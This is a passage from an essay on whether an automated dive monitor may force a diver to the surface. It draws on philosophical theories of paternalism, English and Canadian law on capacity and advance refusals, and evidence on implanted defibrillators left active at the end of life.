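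This agreement is only hypothetical, and Dworkin contrasts it with a case of real consent. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas, because he knows what the Sirens' song will do to him. The crew are fairly well justified in refusing to untie him. A diver who agreed on deck to an ascent is in roughly the same position as Odysseus. If the diver said nothing, we can only ask what a rational diver would have said.

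Most divers would probably accept a rule for rescuing them when they are unconscious, if it also deals with their breathing gas. They would be less likely to accept one that ended the dive at the first lapse of attention. Dworkin makes a similar distinction between requiring seat belts, which barely affects a journey, and banning mountaineering, which would take away something central to some people's lives. He also admits that an argument about what rational people would accept can actually be a moral disagreement, so a designer who asks what a rational diver would want may only be describing a cautious designer's preferences.

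Dworkin ends by requiring the authorities to prove how serious and likely the harm is, and to choose the least restrictive measure that works, even if it is expensive. On this view, a navy that could protect its divers with a second gas supply and a better oxygen sensor could not choose forced ascents to save money.

### Treating a competent person's will as decisive

Someone can do what a person wants and still fail to respect them. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, shows this with two patients who need a feeding tube. Bob understands the operation and refuses it because he thinks the risk is too high. Carl also refuses, but he is confused about where he is and suspects his doctor of a conspiracy. Suppose neither gets the tube. Carl's representative may have decided that his objections outweighed the benefits. Bob's doctor should not make that comparison. If she announces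 that she has considered his wishes and decided against surgery, Bob can object that the decision was his to make.

Groll calls a will like Bob's *structurally decisive*, meaning that it removes the question of what would be good for Bob from the doctor's decision. Carl's will can be at most *substantially decisive*, meaning that it may be the weightiest consideration in working out what is good for him.

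Suppose a monitor's software adds up a risk score and subtracts a large number if the diver refuses help. A high enough risk will still outweigh the refusal, so the monitor treats every diver like Carl. For the monitor to respect a refusal from a capable diver like Bob, that refusal has to end the calculation.

Carl's wishes still matter. Forcing treatment on a patient who resists can do more harm than good, and having some say in their own life may be good for a person even when they are not competent to make the decision. A diver who resists an ascent may hold their breath, which raises the risk of a gas embolism.

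Groll's argument is also relevant to the silent diver. A doctor does not avoid paternalism by operating before Bob learns that he needs surgery. Similarly, a project team that never asks its divers about automatic ascents cannot claim much support from their lack of objections.

### The case for overruling competent people

In *Against Autonomy*, Sarah Conly defends much more interference than Feinberg does. If someone next to her were about to drink antifreeze, mistaking it for a sports drink, she would grab their arm, even if she had told them what it was and they did not believe her. She thinks many ordinary choices are like this, in that people choose badly by the standard of their own goals and information often fails to help. She also finds no natural boundary between informed and uninformed choices, or between voluntary and involuntary ones. In her view, only a comparison of costs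 and benefits can settle when to interfere.

Arneson objects to making the right to decide absolute. He calls it "fanaticism" to insist on the right when the interference is slight and the good at stake is enormous. In the diver's case, a few minutes of lost control might save forty years of life. Arneson also doubts that so much should depend on whether a choice falls just above or below a threshold of voluntariness, since voluntary choices can ruin a life and thoughtless ones can turn out well.

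But the length of an interference is a poor measure of its importance. Overruling one decision about whether to risk one's life for a friend may limit self-government more than a lifetime of compulsory seat belts. Feinberg, whom Arneson quotes, holds that a life belongs to the person who lives it, so that person must decide what to do with it "for better or worse". He also thought that a state with the power to declare people's deepest convictions unsound would inevitably misuse that power.

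Conly's paternalism supports forced ascents less than the title *Against Autonomy* suggests. In her response to the book's critics, she wants interference only to further people's own goals, and says she has never felt competent to rank those goals. She would therefore see no error to correct in a diver who knowingly puts a teammate's life above their own. Nir Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes paternalism that judges people by standards within their own point of view from paternalism that applies an outside standard. Conly's is apparently the first kind. Even that kind leaves some room for abuse, because Ben-Moshe's internal standards include a person's "true" or "ideal" self, and other people can easily imagine an ideal self that agrees with them.

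Arneson's argument holds up better against these replies than Conly's does. It shows that an absolute right is hard to defend when the interference is tiny and the benefit is vast and certain. But a forced ascent is not a tiny interference, and its benefit is far from certain.

### The sliding scale of capacity

In practice, much of the dispute is about capacity. Pugh, who writes on medical ethics, says capacity has a gatekeeping role. Doctors must respect the decisions of patients who have it, but usually treat those who lack it according to what would benefit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes two serious moral errors in judging capacity: failing to protect a person who cannot really decide, and taking a decision away from a person who can.

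In *Deciding for Others* (1989), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock proposed a *sliding scale* on which a riskier choice requires more capacity. A mildly confused patient might therefore have enough capacity to accept a safe drug for a deadly infection, but not enough to refuse it. Feinberg reached a similar position in his later work, arguing that a choice must be "voluntary enough" for the size and permanence of the harm.

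The scale is appealing because nobody would investigate a patient's reasoning as closely over a plaster as over an amputation. But it gives the assessor a great deal of power. An assessor who thinks a choice is terrible will rate it as risky, demand more capacity, and may then find that the person falls short. The assessor could therefore overrule any choice they disliked while claiming to practise only soft paternalism.

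In *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, Culver and Gert (1990) object to using different standards of competence for accepting and refusing treatment. They argue that both decisions require understanding the same facts, so a patient who is competent to accept a treatment is also competent to refuse it. They think doctors who want to overrule a seriously irrational refusal should defend doing so openly rather than relabel the patient as incompetent.

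The scale is easier to defend as a rule about evidence. A person needs the same ability whatever the risk, but an assessor should be surer that the person has it when a mistake could be fatal. This explains why doctors examine dangerous refusals more closely, without implying that refusing takes more intelligence. Becoming surer takes time, however, and a diver on a failing rebreather may have only a minute or two.

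A designer would also have to know which choice is riskier. Staying down is riskier for a diver whose gas is running out, but going straight up may be riskier for a diver who still has long decompression stops to complete. A monitor that always treated ascent as the safe option would require the most capacity from some divers who were right to refuse to ascend.

In *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*, Fogal and Schwan argue that practitioners should stop using decision-making capacity as a test and ask directly who should have authority over a decision. That would stop people from presenting moral judgements as findings of incapacity, but a monitor would still need some measurable condition for acting.

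### People who cannot decide and have said nothing

A long-standing rule in medicine lets doctors treat patients who are unconscious or too ill to decide, as long as the treatment cannot wait and the doctors know of no valid refusal. They may do only what the emergency requires, so a surgeon saving a patient's life may not carry out another operation merely because it is convenient. For a diver with a faulty gas supply, this limit would favour correcting the gas before starting an ascent, if correcting it is enough.

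Lawyers and philosophers have justified the emergency rule in several ways:

- Presumed consent: nearly everyone would agree to the treatment if they could, so doctors may act as though this patient had agreed.
- Necessity: the danger is urgent and nobody can ask the patient, which makes an otherwise unlawful act lawful.
- Best interests: somebody has to decide for the patient, and they should choose what is best for the patient overall.

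Presumed consent, necessity and best interests usually support the same action, but not always. Suppose a diver left the consent form blank but once told a friend that they would hate to have a machine haul them to the surface. The remark would seriously weaken presumed consent and might also defeat necessity. In the English case *Re F* (1990), the judge Lord Goff said that necessity cannot justify acting against a person's known wishes if they were able to form those wishes rationally. Under best interests, the remark would be one consideration among several. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which governs these decisions in England and Wales, requires decision-makers to consider the person's past and present wishes, but does not make every such wish binding.

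Presumed consent is the weakest of these grounds for a diver. It suits a stranger who collapses in the street, whom nobody could have asked, but the navy could have asked the diver an hour earlier. If it chose not to, it is relying on a guess when it could easily have had an answer. Appealing to necessity or best interests is more honest, because it doesn't involve pretending that the diver agreed.

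All of these grounds require the person to be unable to decide. The question in the diver case omits this condition, since it covers overriding people who have not specifically forbidden it. Those people include capable divers who have said nothing but can still be asked.

### The competent patient's right to refuse

When a patient is competent, English law gives much less weight to the danger to their life. The leading example is Ms B, a woman in her forties who was paralysed from the neck down by a bleed in her spinal cord. She could breathe only with a ventilator, and she asked her doctors to switch it off. They found this very hard to accept and proposed other options, including rehabilitation. In March 2002 the High Court judge Elizabeth Butler-Sloss ruled that Ms B had capacity and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully. Ms B moved to another hospital, which switched off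 the ventilator, and she died.

Butler-Sloss warned doctors not to confuse a patient's capacity with the nature of the decision, however grave its consequences, and not to let strong disagreement with the decision affect their assessment. Her warning directly addresses the worry about the sliding scale, although English law has its own version. In *Re T* (1992), the judge Lord Donaldson had said that a more serious decision requires a greater capacity, and that any real doubt that remains should be resolved in favour of preserving life.

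The hospital committed trespass to the person, which does not have to involve a medical act. So the principle could plausibly extend to a rescuer, or to whoever deployed a monitor, if they knowingly forced a mentally capable diver to the surface. Ms B's case establishes that a competent refusal is decisive, but it gives little help to someone who has two minutes to judge whether a refusal is competent, because her doctors had months to obtain expert assessments. Lord Donaldson's remark about doubt is more useful in that situation, provided that the ascent is the course more likely to preserve life.

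### Orders, the team and the mission

Military service adds reasons for intervening that have nothing to do with the diver's good. Groll gives the example of Eleanor, an employer who bans trans fats from the staff canteen for her employees' health, although they all object. He thinks she wrongs them. If she had imposed the ban to cut costs, it would not have been paternalistic. Similarly, a commander may recall a diver because the task is finished or the navy needs that diver tomorrow.

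The authority to give an order does not automatically include the authority to carry it out on someone's body. A diver ordered to surface still performs the ascent and can disobey for a good reason, such as a missed decompression stop, but an automatic ascent removes that possibility. Armed forces also differ over how much bodily control service involves. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States required troops in the region to have the anthrax vaccine, but Britain made it voluntary.

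Danger to other people is a stronger reason to override someone's wishes. Mill thought that nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but that a soldier should be punished for being drunk on duty. A diver who is confused while handling explosives, or whose collapse would force a teammate into a dangerous rescue, puts others at risk, so even someone who rejects all paternalism can accept stopping that diver. Mill added that harm to others can justify interference but does not always. For the diver handling explosives, the least restrictive remedy might be to take them away.

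The danger to others has to be real. Dworkin mentions a Rhode Island court that upheld a motorcycle helmet law partly because injured riders might become a burden on the public, but he found this reasoning dubious. Nearly every death burdens someone, so if any burden were enough, almost no risk would be purely a person's own.

*Can identity-relative paternalism shift the focus from the principle of autonomy?* (2023) discusses a recent attempt to extend "others" to include a person's later self. On this view, if someone will be psychologically very different in thirty years, harming that future person is rather like harming a stranger. The argument might support stopping a young person from smoking, but it has little force for a diver who may die within minutes, except perhaps when the likely result is severe brain damage rather than death.

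Concern for others can also count against a rescue. A diver who surfaces during a covert operation may expose the whole team, and one who leaves early may abandon a partner. If the navy is willing to bring divers up for the sake of the mission, it may also be willing to leave them down for the same reason. Divers would need to know this to give informed consent to the monitor.

### Whether it matters that a machine acts

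Groll considers two explanations of why paternalism wrongs competent people. The first is that they have authority over their own good. If so, a machine that lifts a capable diver against their will wrongs the diver in the same way as a supervisor who presses the button, although the people who deployed the machine are to blame. The second, which Groll prefers, is that the wrong lies in the paternalist's belief that a person who could judge well is failing to do so. A monitor presumably has no such belief, but its designers may. If they wrote the rule because they expected capable divers to choose badly, they insult those divers even though a machine carries out the rule.

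A machine may also be worse at finding out what the diver wants. A supervisor can ask why the diver is staying down and understand an unexpected answer, such as that a teammate is caught in a net, while a monitor that measures only heart rate and oxygen cannot. This is more a limit of particular equipment than of machines in general. A monitor with a voice link and a good language model might learn the diver's reasons better than a supervisor who has only a screen of vital signs.

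The larger difference is that a monitor applies a rule that somebody wrote beforehand. Conly would welcome this in some respects, because she supports paternalistic laws but not interference by private individuals, who act without scrutiny and are too likely to be wrong. She is more hesitant about institutions such as medicine, because the people affected cannot vote out those who make the rules. Thaddeus Pope notes that the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress defend particular acts of hard paternalism but not policies of it, which is nearly the opposite of Conly's view. Anyone who agrees with them may think that a supervisor could rightly overrule a capable diver in some extraordinary case, but has a good reason not to automate hard paternalism, because a threshold in software would turn that exception into a policy.

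### How each position would decide the diver case

The table covers cases where the danger is real, an ascent is likely to help, no milder measure would work and nobody else is at risk. In the first three situations, the diver can no longer decide. In the last, the diver is refusing and may or may not have capacity. Several entries extend a position to a case its author did not discuss, and the legal entries apply English medical law by analogy.

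| Position | Consent in advance | Silence | Refusal in advance | Refusal now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | Yes | Yes, if the diver is delirious or there is no time to warn them of certain harm | Probably not, if the diver understood the risk | Only a warning, unless the diver is delirious or similarly impaired |
| Feinberg (soft paternalism) | Yes | Yes | No, if the refusal was voluntary and covers this danger | Only if the choice is not voluntary enough, or briefly to find out |
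| Dworkin (rational agreement) | Yes, as with Odysseus | Yes, if rational divers would accept the rule | Probably not, since a real refusal is better evidence than an imagined agreement | Yes if the diver's reasoning is impaired, and otherwise rarely |
| Groll (decisive will) | Yes, because it follows the diver's will | Yes, although it is paternalistic | No | No if the diver is competent; if not, the refusal counts towards what is good for them |
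| Conly (costs and benefits) | Yes | Yes, under a properly examined rule | Only if the refusal defeats the diver's own goals | Only if the refusal defeats the diver's own goals |
| Arneson (no absolute right) | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, if the benefit is very large and the interference slight | Sometimes, on the same condition |
| English medical law | Yes, if it is in the diver's best interests | Yes, if it is in the diver's best interests | No, if the refusal is valid and applies | No if the diver has capacity; if not, best interests decide |

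## Recording consent, refusal and advance instructions

On nearly every view of paternalism, whether anyone may bring a diver who can no longer make decisions to the surface depends partly on what the diver said before the dive. So someone has to ask the diver beforehand, and the answer has to reach the person or monitor that will act on it. In medicine, which has used advance instructions since the 1970s, both steps still often go wrong.

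### A procedure for asking

In the diver case, the project team worried most about complacency, because people who use equipment every day soon treat consent as something they have already given. King's College London therefore suggests a physical check at start-up for every new user or session. The case does not specify who should ask the diver.

A workable procedure would probably have two stages. Some weeks before an operation, a diving doctor outside the diver's chain of command would explain what the monitor can and cannot detect, how often it might be wrong, and how an ascent can injure the diver. Ideally the diver would already have experienced low oxygen in training. Then, on deck, the diver would enter their choices on the equipment, and the monitor would display them in plain words for the diver to confirm. The long conversation matters because, as the philosopher Kate Devitt notes,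 medical directives carry more legal weight after sustained discussion with experts than after a single chat. Devitt proposes similar "advance control directives" for autonomous weapons.

The diver would answer four separate questions, so that agreeing to one thing does not imply agreeing to another.

| Question | Choices |
|---|---|
| Who may monitor you? | A human, an AI, both, or nobody |
| What may they do while you can still decide? | Warn you only, or also alert a supervisor or teammate |
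| What may they do if you cannot decide? | Nothing more, correct your breathing gas, or also start an ascent |
| What if your instruction fits the situation badly? | Follow it exactly, or let a named human depart from it |

At the surface, the diver should be able to withdraw any answer at any time without giving a reason. Underwater, a diver who refused ascents and now signals for help should get help at once. A diver who agreed to an ascent and now cancels it may be confused, so the monitor can reasonably require a *response check*, a prompt that a capable person can answer to stop the monitor from acting. Some legal systems make a similar distinction. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) reports that Germans can revoke an advance refusal of treatment without formalities.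 In the Netherlands, someone who has agreed in advance to compulsory psychiatric treatment must meet the same conditions to revoke the agreement as to make it.

If a diver has not recorded a choice, the automatic ascent should stay off until they do. A diver would then be underwater without a recorded choice only by mistake, such as after borrowing a teammate's equipment. In that case the monitor could still warn the diver and call for help. If the diver cannot respond and will probably die, the emergency rule in medicine would support the smallest intervention likely to save them.

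### Whether a diver under command can choose freely

A diver's signature is little evidence of consent if the diver had no real choice. According to King's College London, a mobster's threat clearly invalidates consent, but an employer's threat to fire someone who won't take on a project may not. A navy is usually closer to the employer, but it has far more control over its people's lives. King's College London wants service members to have a free choice where possible, and to know they have it. Where consent isn't feasible, they should still be informed and involved as much as circumstances allow.

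English judges have asked whether outside influence led a patient to depart from their own wishes. Under that test, the most useful evidence is how a team treats a diver who refuses automatic ascents. If that diver loses their place on the team, their teammates' consent is weak evidence of what the teammates want. Some pressure is legitimate, however, as when a diver objects to working with a partner who has refused rescue. The objection may be reasonable because the diver might feel bound to attempt a rescue anyway.

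To reduce the pressure on divers to agree, the navy could withhold their answers from the commander, though the supervisor must see them. It could also guarantee that declining carries no penalty, and offer some dives without the automatic ascent. Divers may also feel pressure to refuse if their unit admires those who want no help, so the doctor should question refusals as carefully as agreements.

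If the navy makes monitoring compulsory, it should give an order and defend it as the least restrictive measure that works. Collecting signatures from people who could not have refused would only make the order look like consent.

### A sample instruction

A diver might write the following instruction, which seems clear enough on deck:

1. A supervisor and an AI may both monitor me.
2. If my readings become abnormal, warn me first.
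3. If I become incapacitated, bring me to the surface.
4. Do not bring me up during a decompression stop.
5. Once I am incapacitated, ignore my objections.
6. Do not bring me up if that would endanger the team.
7. This instruction applies until I withdraw it.

Only the first two clauses would be fairly easy to apply in an emergency, but the second is useless if the first abnormal reading is a convulsion.

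| Clause | How it fails | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| 3. "Incapacitated" | It might mean unconscious, or merely slow and confused | "If I miss a set number of prompts, or convulse" |
| 3. "Bring me to the surface" | The gas in the rebreather may contain too little oxygen to breathe at the surface | "Correct my gas first, and start an ascent only if that fails" |
| 4. Decompression stops | The diver's gas may run out during a stop | "Unless I would probably die before completing the stop" |
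| 5. Objections | A diver may object because a teammate is trapped | "Ignore my objections only if I also fail the response check" |
| 6. Danger to the team | The monitor may know nothing about the team's situation | "The supervisor decides this, and if nobody can reach the supervisor, start the ascent" |
| 7. Withdrawal | Pressing "cancel" at depth might withdraw the instruction or only stop one ascent | "Cancelling stops one ascent, and the instruction ends with this dive" |

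Advance instructions are hardest to follow when their clauses conflict. If a diver convulses during a decompression stop, clause 3 requires an ascent and clause 4 forbids it. A human can try to work out which clause mattered more to the diver, but software needs a priority that somebody set beforehand. The doctor should take the diver through a few such conflicts and record which clause the diver wants to prevail.

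Better drafting cannot fully solve this problem, because people write instructions with particular situations in mind. Kusterbeck, a medical journalist, describes a woman with diabetes whose directive ruled out dialysis. She later developed an unrelated illness, amyloidosis, lost the ability to decide, and went into kidney failure. Her doctors thought dialysis might now help, but neither they nor her family could tell whether her refusal still applied. A brief statement of the diver's reasons would help in such cases. For example, "no ascents, because I do not trust the sensors" and "no ascents, because I will not leave my partner" call for different responses once the partner is safe.

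### The legal form of an advance refusal

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows an adult with capacity to refuse a specified treatment in advance. The refusal takes effect if they later lack the capacity to consent to that treatment. It can usually be spoken, but a refusal of life-sustaining treatment must meet stricter conditions:

- The refusal is in writing, with a statement that it applies even if life is at risk.
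- The person signs it, or someone else signs in their presence and at their direction.
- The person signs or acknowledges the signature in front of a witness, who also signs.

A valid advance refusal that fits the circumstances has the same force as a capable patient's refusal when treatment is proposed. It stops being valid if the person withdraws it while capable, later gives an attorney authority over the same decision, or does anything else "clearly inconsistent" with it. It also does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that something unforeseen has happened that would have changed the person's mind.

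Canada's best-known case, *Malette v. Shulman* (Ontario Court of Appeal, 1990), involved a much less formal document. In 1979, an ambulance brought Georgette Malette, a 57-year-old Jehovah's Witness, to hospital unconscious after a car crash. A nurse found a signed card in her purse that refused blood under any circumstances. David Shulman, the doctor on duty, knew about the card but gave her blood when her condition worsened, and continued after her daughter arrived and objected. Malette recovered well and sued him. The trial judge accepted that the treatment may have saved her life but awarded her $20,000 for battery, and the appeal court upheld the award.

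Shulman argued that Malette might have changed her faith, signed under pressure or misunderstood the risks. The court replied that he had no evidence for any of this. Without the card, he could have given the blood because he would have had no reason to think she would refuse it, but once he knew of her refusal, he could no longer assume her consent.

Malette's card had no date and no witness, so under the 2005 Act it would not have bound an English doctor, though it would have been strong evidence of what she wanted. Ruck Keene (2026), in *Advance Decisions*, calls advance instructions "very powerful, but very brittle". He recommends adding a statement of values, which can guide others if the formal refusal fails. If anyone might later doubt the person's capacity, he also recommends having someone qualified confirm it when the person signs.

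Small mistakes on a form can have serious effects. A man with motor neurone disease, whom the court called XB, used eye movements to approve a refusal of life support. The form had a "valid until" box, and one of the professionals present filled in a date without asking him. The case reached court only days before that date, when XB could no longer make a new decision. The judge found that he had never agreed to a time limit. For the diver, an expiry at the end of each dive is safer than a calendar date, which could fall in the middle of an emergency.

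A correct form can also fail to reach the people who need it. Doctors fed Brenda Grant artificially for 22 months against her advance decision, which the hospital had mislaid. The hospital trust later paid her family £45,000.

The Act probably does not cover an automatic ascent, because it deals with treatment by someone providing health care, and a dive supervisor may not be doing that. A diver's refusal could still matter under the older law of trespass. A navy that wants refusals to be upheld should still follow the Act's formalities, including the words "even if my life is at risk". Consent to an ascent has less legal force than a refusal, since nobody can use an advance decision to demand treatment. The consent would mainly be evidence of what the diver wanted.

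### Instructions to ignore later objections

Clause 5 of the sample is a *self-binding instruction*, an instruction to others to disregard the person's own later objections in stated circumstances. Psychiatrists have the most experience with these, which are often called "Ulysses contracts". *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* describes them as documents that the patient and a member of the treatment team both sign. The patient agrees in advance to involuntary treatment in a specified kind of crisis, and cannot revoke the agreement during such a crisis.

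According to Gloeckler and colleagues, Dutch law requires someone to assess the patient's capacity when the patient makes such a directive. The directive must specify what will trigger it, what treatment the patient wants and for how long, when it expires, and whom to contact. Before doctors use it, a second, independent psychiatrist must review the case and a judge must authorise the treatment. A diver could write a directive with the required content, but nobody can consult a judge during a dive. The safeguards would have to come before the dive, through independent review of the triggers and testing of the monitor that detects them.

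English law is more reluctant to hold people to their advance instructions. Ruck Keene explains that an advance refusal cannot require others to ignore later behaviour that contradicts it. In a 2021 case, the judge held that a person's actions can invalidate their refusal even after they lose capacity, if those actions are clearly inconsistent with the refusal remaining their fixed decision. By analogy, a confused diver who had refused any ascent might invalidate that refusal by repeatedly signalling to come up. The Law Commission similarly thought that advance consent to confinement should not apply if the person's actions clearly indicate that nobody should rely on it. This is a problem for clause 5, whose purpose is to keep consent in force despite such resistance.

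Many people who might use self-binding instructions want them. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed an online survey of 932 people with bipolar disorder, of whom 719 (77%) thought it a good idea for their advance plans to prevail even if they disagreed during an episode. Of the 565 written explanations studied, 463 supported the idea, and 411 of those supporters said that illness distorts their thinking. One, who already used such an arrangement, wrote that it "gives back the power to me".

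Of the 65 people who rejected the idea in writing, about half raised practical worries, such as a plan going out of date, and 26 thought their wishes when unwell were still valid. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human".

The survey probably overstates support. Only 5.6% of the people on the charity's mailing list completed it, and the question opened with the statement that some people think self-binding statements are a good idea. But the respondents' reasons are hard to dismiss because they come from experience of these episodes. Of those who explained their answers, 62% had spent time in hospital.

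Those reasons only partly transfer to divers. Most respondents described a distinct shift from well to unwell, which they knew from experience. A diver's judgement may decline gradually, and few divers will have experienced real impairment at depth. Training with low oxygen could provide some of that experience. Even so, a diver has better grounds for a binding advance instruction that covers severe confusion than for one that covers every lapse a sensor might detect.

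### Whether an earlier self may bind a later one

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the strongest defence of binding advance instructions. *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) recounts his discussion of Margo, a woman with advanced dementia whom a medical student called one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still competent, had refused in advance all but palliative treatment if she developed dementia. She now has pneumonia, which will kill her without treatment, and in Bae's version she says she enjoys her life and wants to go on living.

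Dworkin would follow the refusal. He thought autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and values. Margo can no longer do this, but she did it earlier when she decided how her life should end. Dworkin called a person's authority over their later self *precedent autonomy*. He also distinguished *critical interests*, which concern what makes a life go well as a whole, from *experiential interests* in enjoying particular moments. On this view, Margo's present pleasure does not outweigh her earlier judgement about her whole life.

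The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser would treat Margo. Dresser argued that healthy people often know little about living with dementia and imagine it to be worse than it is, so Margo's refusal was poorly informed. Margo might also have come to value contentment more than the abilities she has lost. Dresser did not think the state should let a contented person die because of a guess that person made years earlier.

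Bae mostly sides with Dworkin but would read each directive as a conditional. If Margo refused treatment because she expected to lose self-awareness, her carers should check whether she has lost it, but should not replace her standard with their own. This approach suits a monitor because its rules are already conditional, as long as those conditions match the diver's reasons.

Dresser's objection is weak when a diver agreed to an ascent and then resists it. The confusion will probably last minutes, and the diver will usually recover with the same values they had when they signed. Her argument is much stronger for a diver who refused all ascents and now, though confused, clearly wants to live. Dworkin's argument seems to require leaving that diver down, which is hard to accept because a mistake would be fatal and a diver who was brought up could explain the refusal afterwards. A reasonable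 rule is that a plea for help overrides an earlier refusal unless the diver expressly said in advance that such a plea should be ignored. Even then, English law would probably not enforce the refusal.

### How strictly people want others to follow their instructions

People differ in how strictly they want their advance instructions followed. For *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?* (1992), Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want to continue treatment if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and how much freedom doctors and relatives should have to override that choice. Of these patients, 39% would allow no freedom, 31% would allow complete freedom, and the rest were in between.

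Jordan Potter and colleagues (2025), whose work Kusterbeck reports, found a similar division when they examined a form that asks patients whether their written instructions or their chosen representative should have the final say. The 143 selections split almost evenly. In interviews with 74 patients, those who preferred the document often worried that relatives would act on emotion, or wanted to spare them the decision. Those who preferred a representative thought something unexpected might happen.

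That is why the fourth question on the diver's form matters. The answer also affects how much can be automated. A machine could carry out an instruction that the diver wants followed exactly, provided the wording is good enough. If the diver wants someone to use judgement, a human has to be able to understand the situation in time, and the form should ask what the monitor should do if no such human is available.

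### Predicting what a silent person would want

When someone has left no instructions, software might help predict what they would have chosen. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found that relatives and other representatives predicted patients' treatment choices correctly only about 68% of the time. Researchers have since proposed predicting those choices from surveys of similar patients. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues suggested training a language model on a person's own writings and past decisions.

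Critics worry that systems that predict patients' wishes would replace one form of paternalism with another. *Artificial intelligence paternalism* (2023), a commentary on one proposal, calls for safeguards before hospitals use these predictions. It notes that most living wills in intensive care are generic and lack context. This is a reason to seek better evidence of patients' wishes, but a model trained on vague documents may only produce guesses that appear more certain than they are.

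It is not entirely fair to call a system paternalistic if it is designed to predict what the person would want. Asking a doctor what would be best for the patient may be more paternalistic. But the usual argument for prediction is that human representatives are biased, and people are also biased about themselves. A designer who applied that argument to patients themselves could let the software overrule a competent patient's own statement, on the grounds that its predictions reflected the patient's "real" preferences more accurately.

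Suppose 95% of divers in a navy accept automatic ascents. A model with little other information would predict that every diver who has not stated a choice accepts them, and would be wrong about those who object, whom the form is meant to protect. As with presumed consent, the navy could have asked them. A prediction should not count as consent, but it might still serve as evidence for a supervisor who has to interpret a diver's wishes in an emergency that the form did not cover.

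### When the instruction never reaches the machine

Even a clear and valid instruction has no effect if the machine keeps its old settings. This has happened to many people with an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator, a device under the skin that detects dangerously fast heart rhythms and can correct them with rapid pacing or an electric shock. The shock can be very painful for a conscious patient. Near the end of life, patients often have a do-not-resuscitate order, which tells staff not to attempt resuscitation if the heart stops. The defibrillator will still go on treating the dying person's heart unless someone reprogrammes it.

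In *Toward a Less Painful Death*, Foley describes a man in home hospice care whose defibrillator shocked him 33 times as he died in his wife's arms. Apparently nobody had discussed switching it off.

The best evidence on how often this happens comes from Sweden. Gerstenfeld notes in *Are Implanted Defibrillator Therapies Deactivated at End of Life?* that Sweden requires every implanted defibrillator to be removed after death. Annika Kinch Westerdahl and colleagues (2014) could therefore read the devices' records instead of relying on what families or staff remembered. Of 125 patients, 31% had received a shock in their last 24 hours. About half of the 125 had a do-not-resuscitate order, and in 65% of those with an order, the shock function was still on a day before death. Most of the patients had received a defibrillator after a dangerous heart rhythm, so shocks may be less common among patients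 who received one as a precaution.

A smaller study, *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter defibrillator in Japanese patients with end‐stage heart failure*, found the same gap. Of 39 patients with do-not-resuscitate orders, 27 never had their defibrillator deactivated. Five patients received shocks after the decision not to resuscitate them, and another received one just before staff switched the device off.

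*Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life* (al Jaff, Egorova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the records of 1,606 patients of a Dutch hospital who died between 2006 and 2022. Staff had switched off the ICD's shock function before death in 42% of them. The annual figure rose from 7% in 2006 to 59% in 2022, but most of the increase came before 2015. A third of the deactivations took place on the last day of life. Not every active device was a failure, since some patients died suddenly and others may have wanted treatment to the end. But 11% of all the patients had a new device fitted in their last year, which would have been a good time to ask them about deactivation.

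The failure has several causes. Two studies covered in Cardiac Rhythm News' *Two studies report on missed opportunities to avoid painful shocks* found that many patients did not know the device could be switched off. Heart failure also has an unpredictable course, so doctors may wait too long. The British Heart Rhythm Society's guideline, *Discontinuation of implantable cardioverter defibrillator shock therapies towards the end of life*, notes that dying patients are often cared for by teams that know little about these devices. Responsibility is also unclear, and a 2025 review, *The difficult discussion on the deactivation of implantable cardioverter devices*, concluded that each practitioner's role still needs defining.

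Devices can also be deactivated without a recorded conversation. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillators at the end of life* cites a Dutch study in which 42% of patients had their device deactivated but only 35% had discussed it. Staff may have spoken to relatives instead, or failed to write the discussion down.

BNSSG ICB's *Deactivation of an implantable cardioverter defibrillator*, current guidance from the NHS body for the Bristol area, treats resuscitation and deactivation as separate decisions but advises staff to raise deactivation when they complete the resuscitation form, when the battery needs replacing, on referral to a hospice, and at least once a year. In an emergency, HPAL's *ICD deactivation towards the end of life* advises taping a magnet to the chest over the device. The magnet stops the shocks only while it is in place, and a specialist must still reprogramme the device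 afterwards.

A diver's monitor could fail in the same way if the diver signs a form in the medical office and a technician configures the equipment from a standard template. The monitor might then bring up a diver who had refused ascents, or fail to help one who had agreed to them. It would be safest to make the monitor's setting the official record, so that no second document can contradict it. The diver and the supervisor would both read it back before the dive, and any later change would appear on both their displays. If the monitor could not load the diver's instruction, it would report this on deck, while there was still time to ask the diver.

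## Judging from sensor data whether the person can still decide

Even if the monitor correctly receives the diver's instruction to "start an ascent if I cannot decide", someone or something still has to determine when the diver cannot decide. No sensor directly measures whether a person can understand and weigh a decision. Sensors measure signals such as oxygen saturation, heart rate, movement and reaction time. Judging capacity from these measurements takes three inferences: from the signal to the state of the body, from the body to the state of the mind, and from the mind to the ability to make this particular decision.

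### From a signal to a finding about capacity

A diver's sensor might read 82% oxygen saturation. The sensor is probably a pulse oximeter, which shines light into the skin and estimates how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. In their 2024 review, Beatty and colleagues treat readings above 95% as healthy and below 90% as generally hypoxic, so 82% looks bad. But these devices become less accurate as saturation falls, and manufacturers usually calibrate them only between 70% and 100%. Skin tone, movement, body temperature and blood flow also affect the reading. If carbon monoxide has contaminated the breathing gas, it binds to haemoglobin and can raise the displayed saturation while the diver's tissues are short of oxygen.

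Adding sensors is of limited help because different problems produce similar signs. The review lists heart rate as a possible indicator for nine of the 17 diving disorders it covers. The right response depends on the cause. Ascending relieves narcosis, but it can make a diver black out if the rebreather is low on oxygen.

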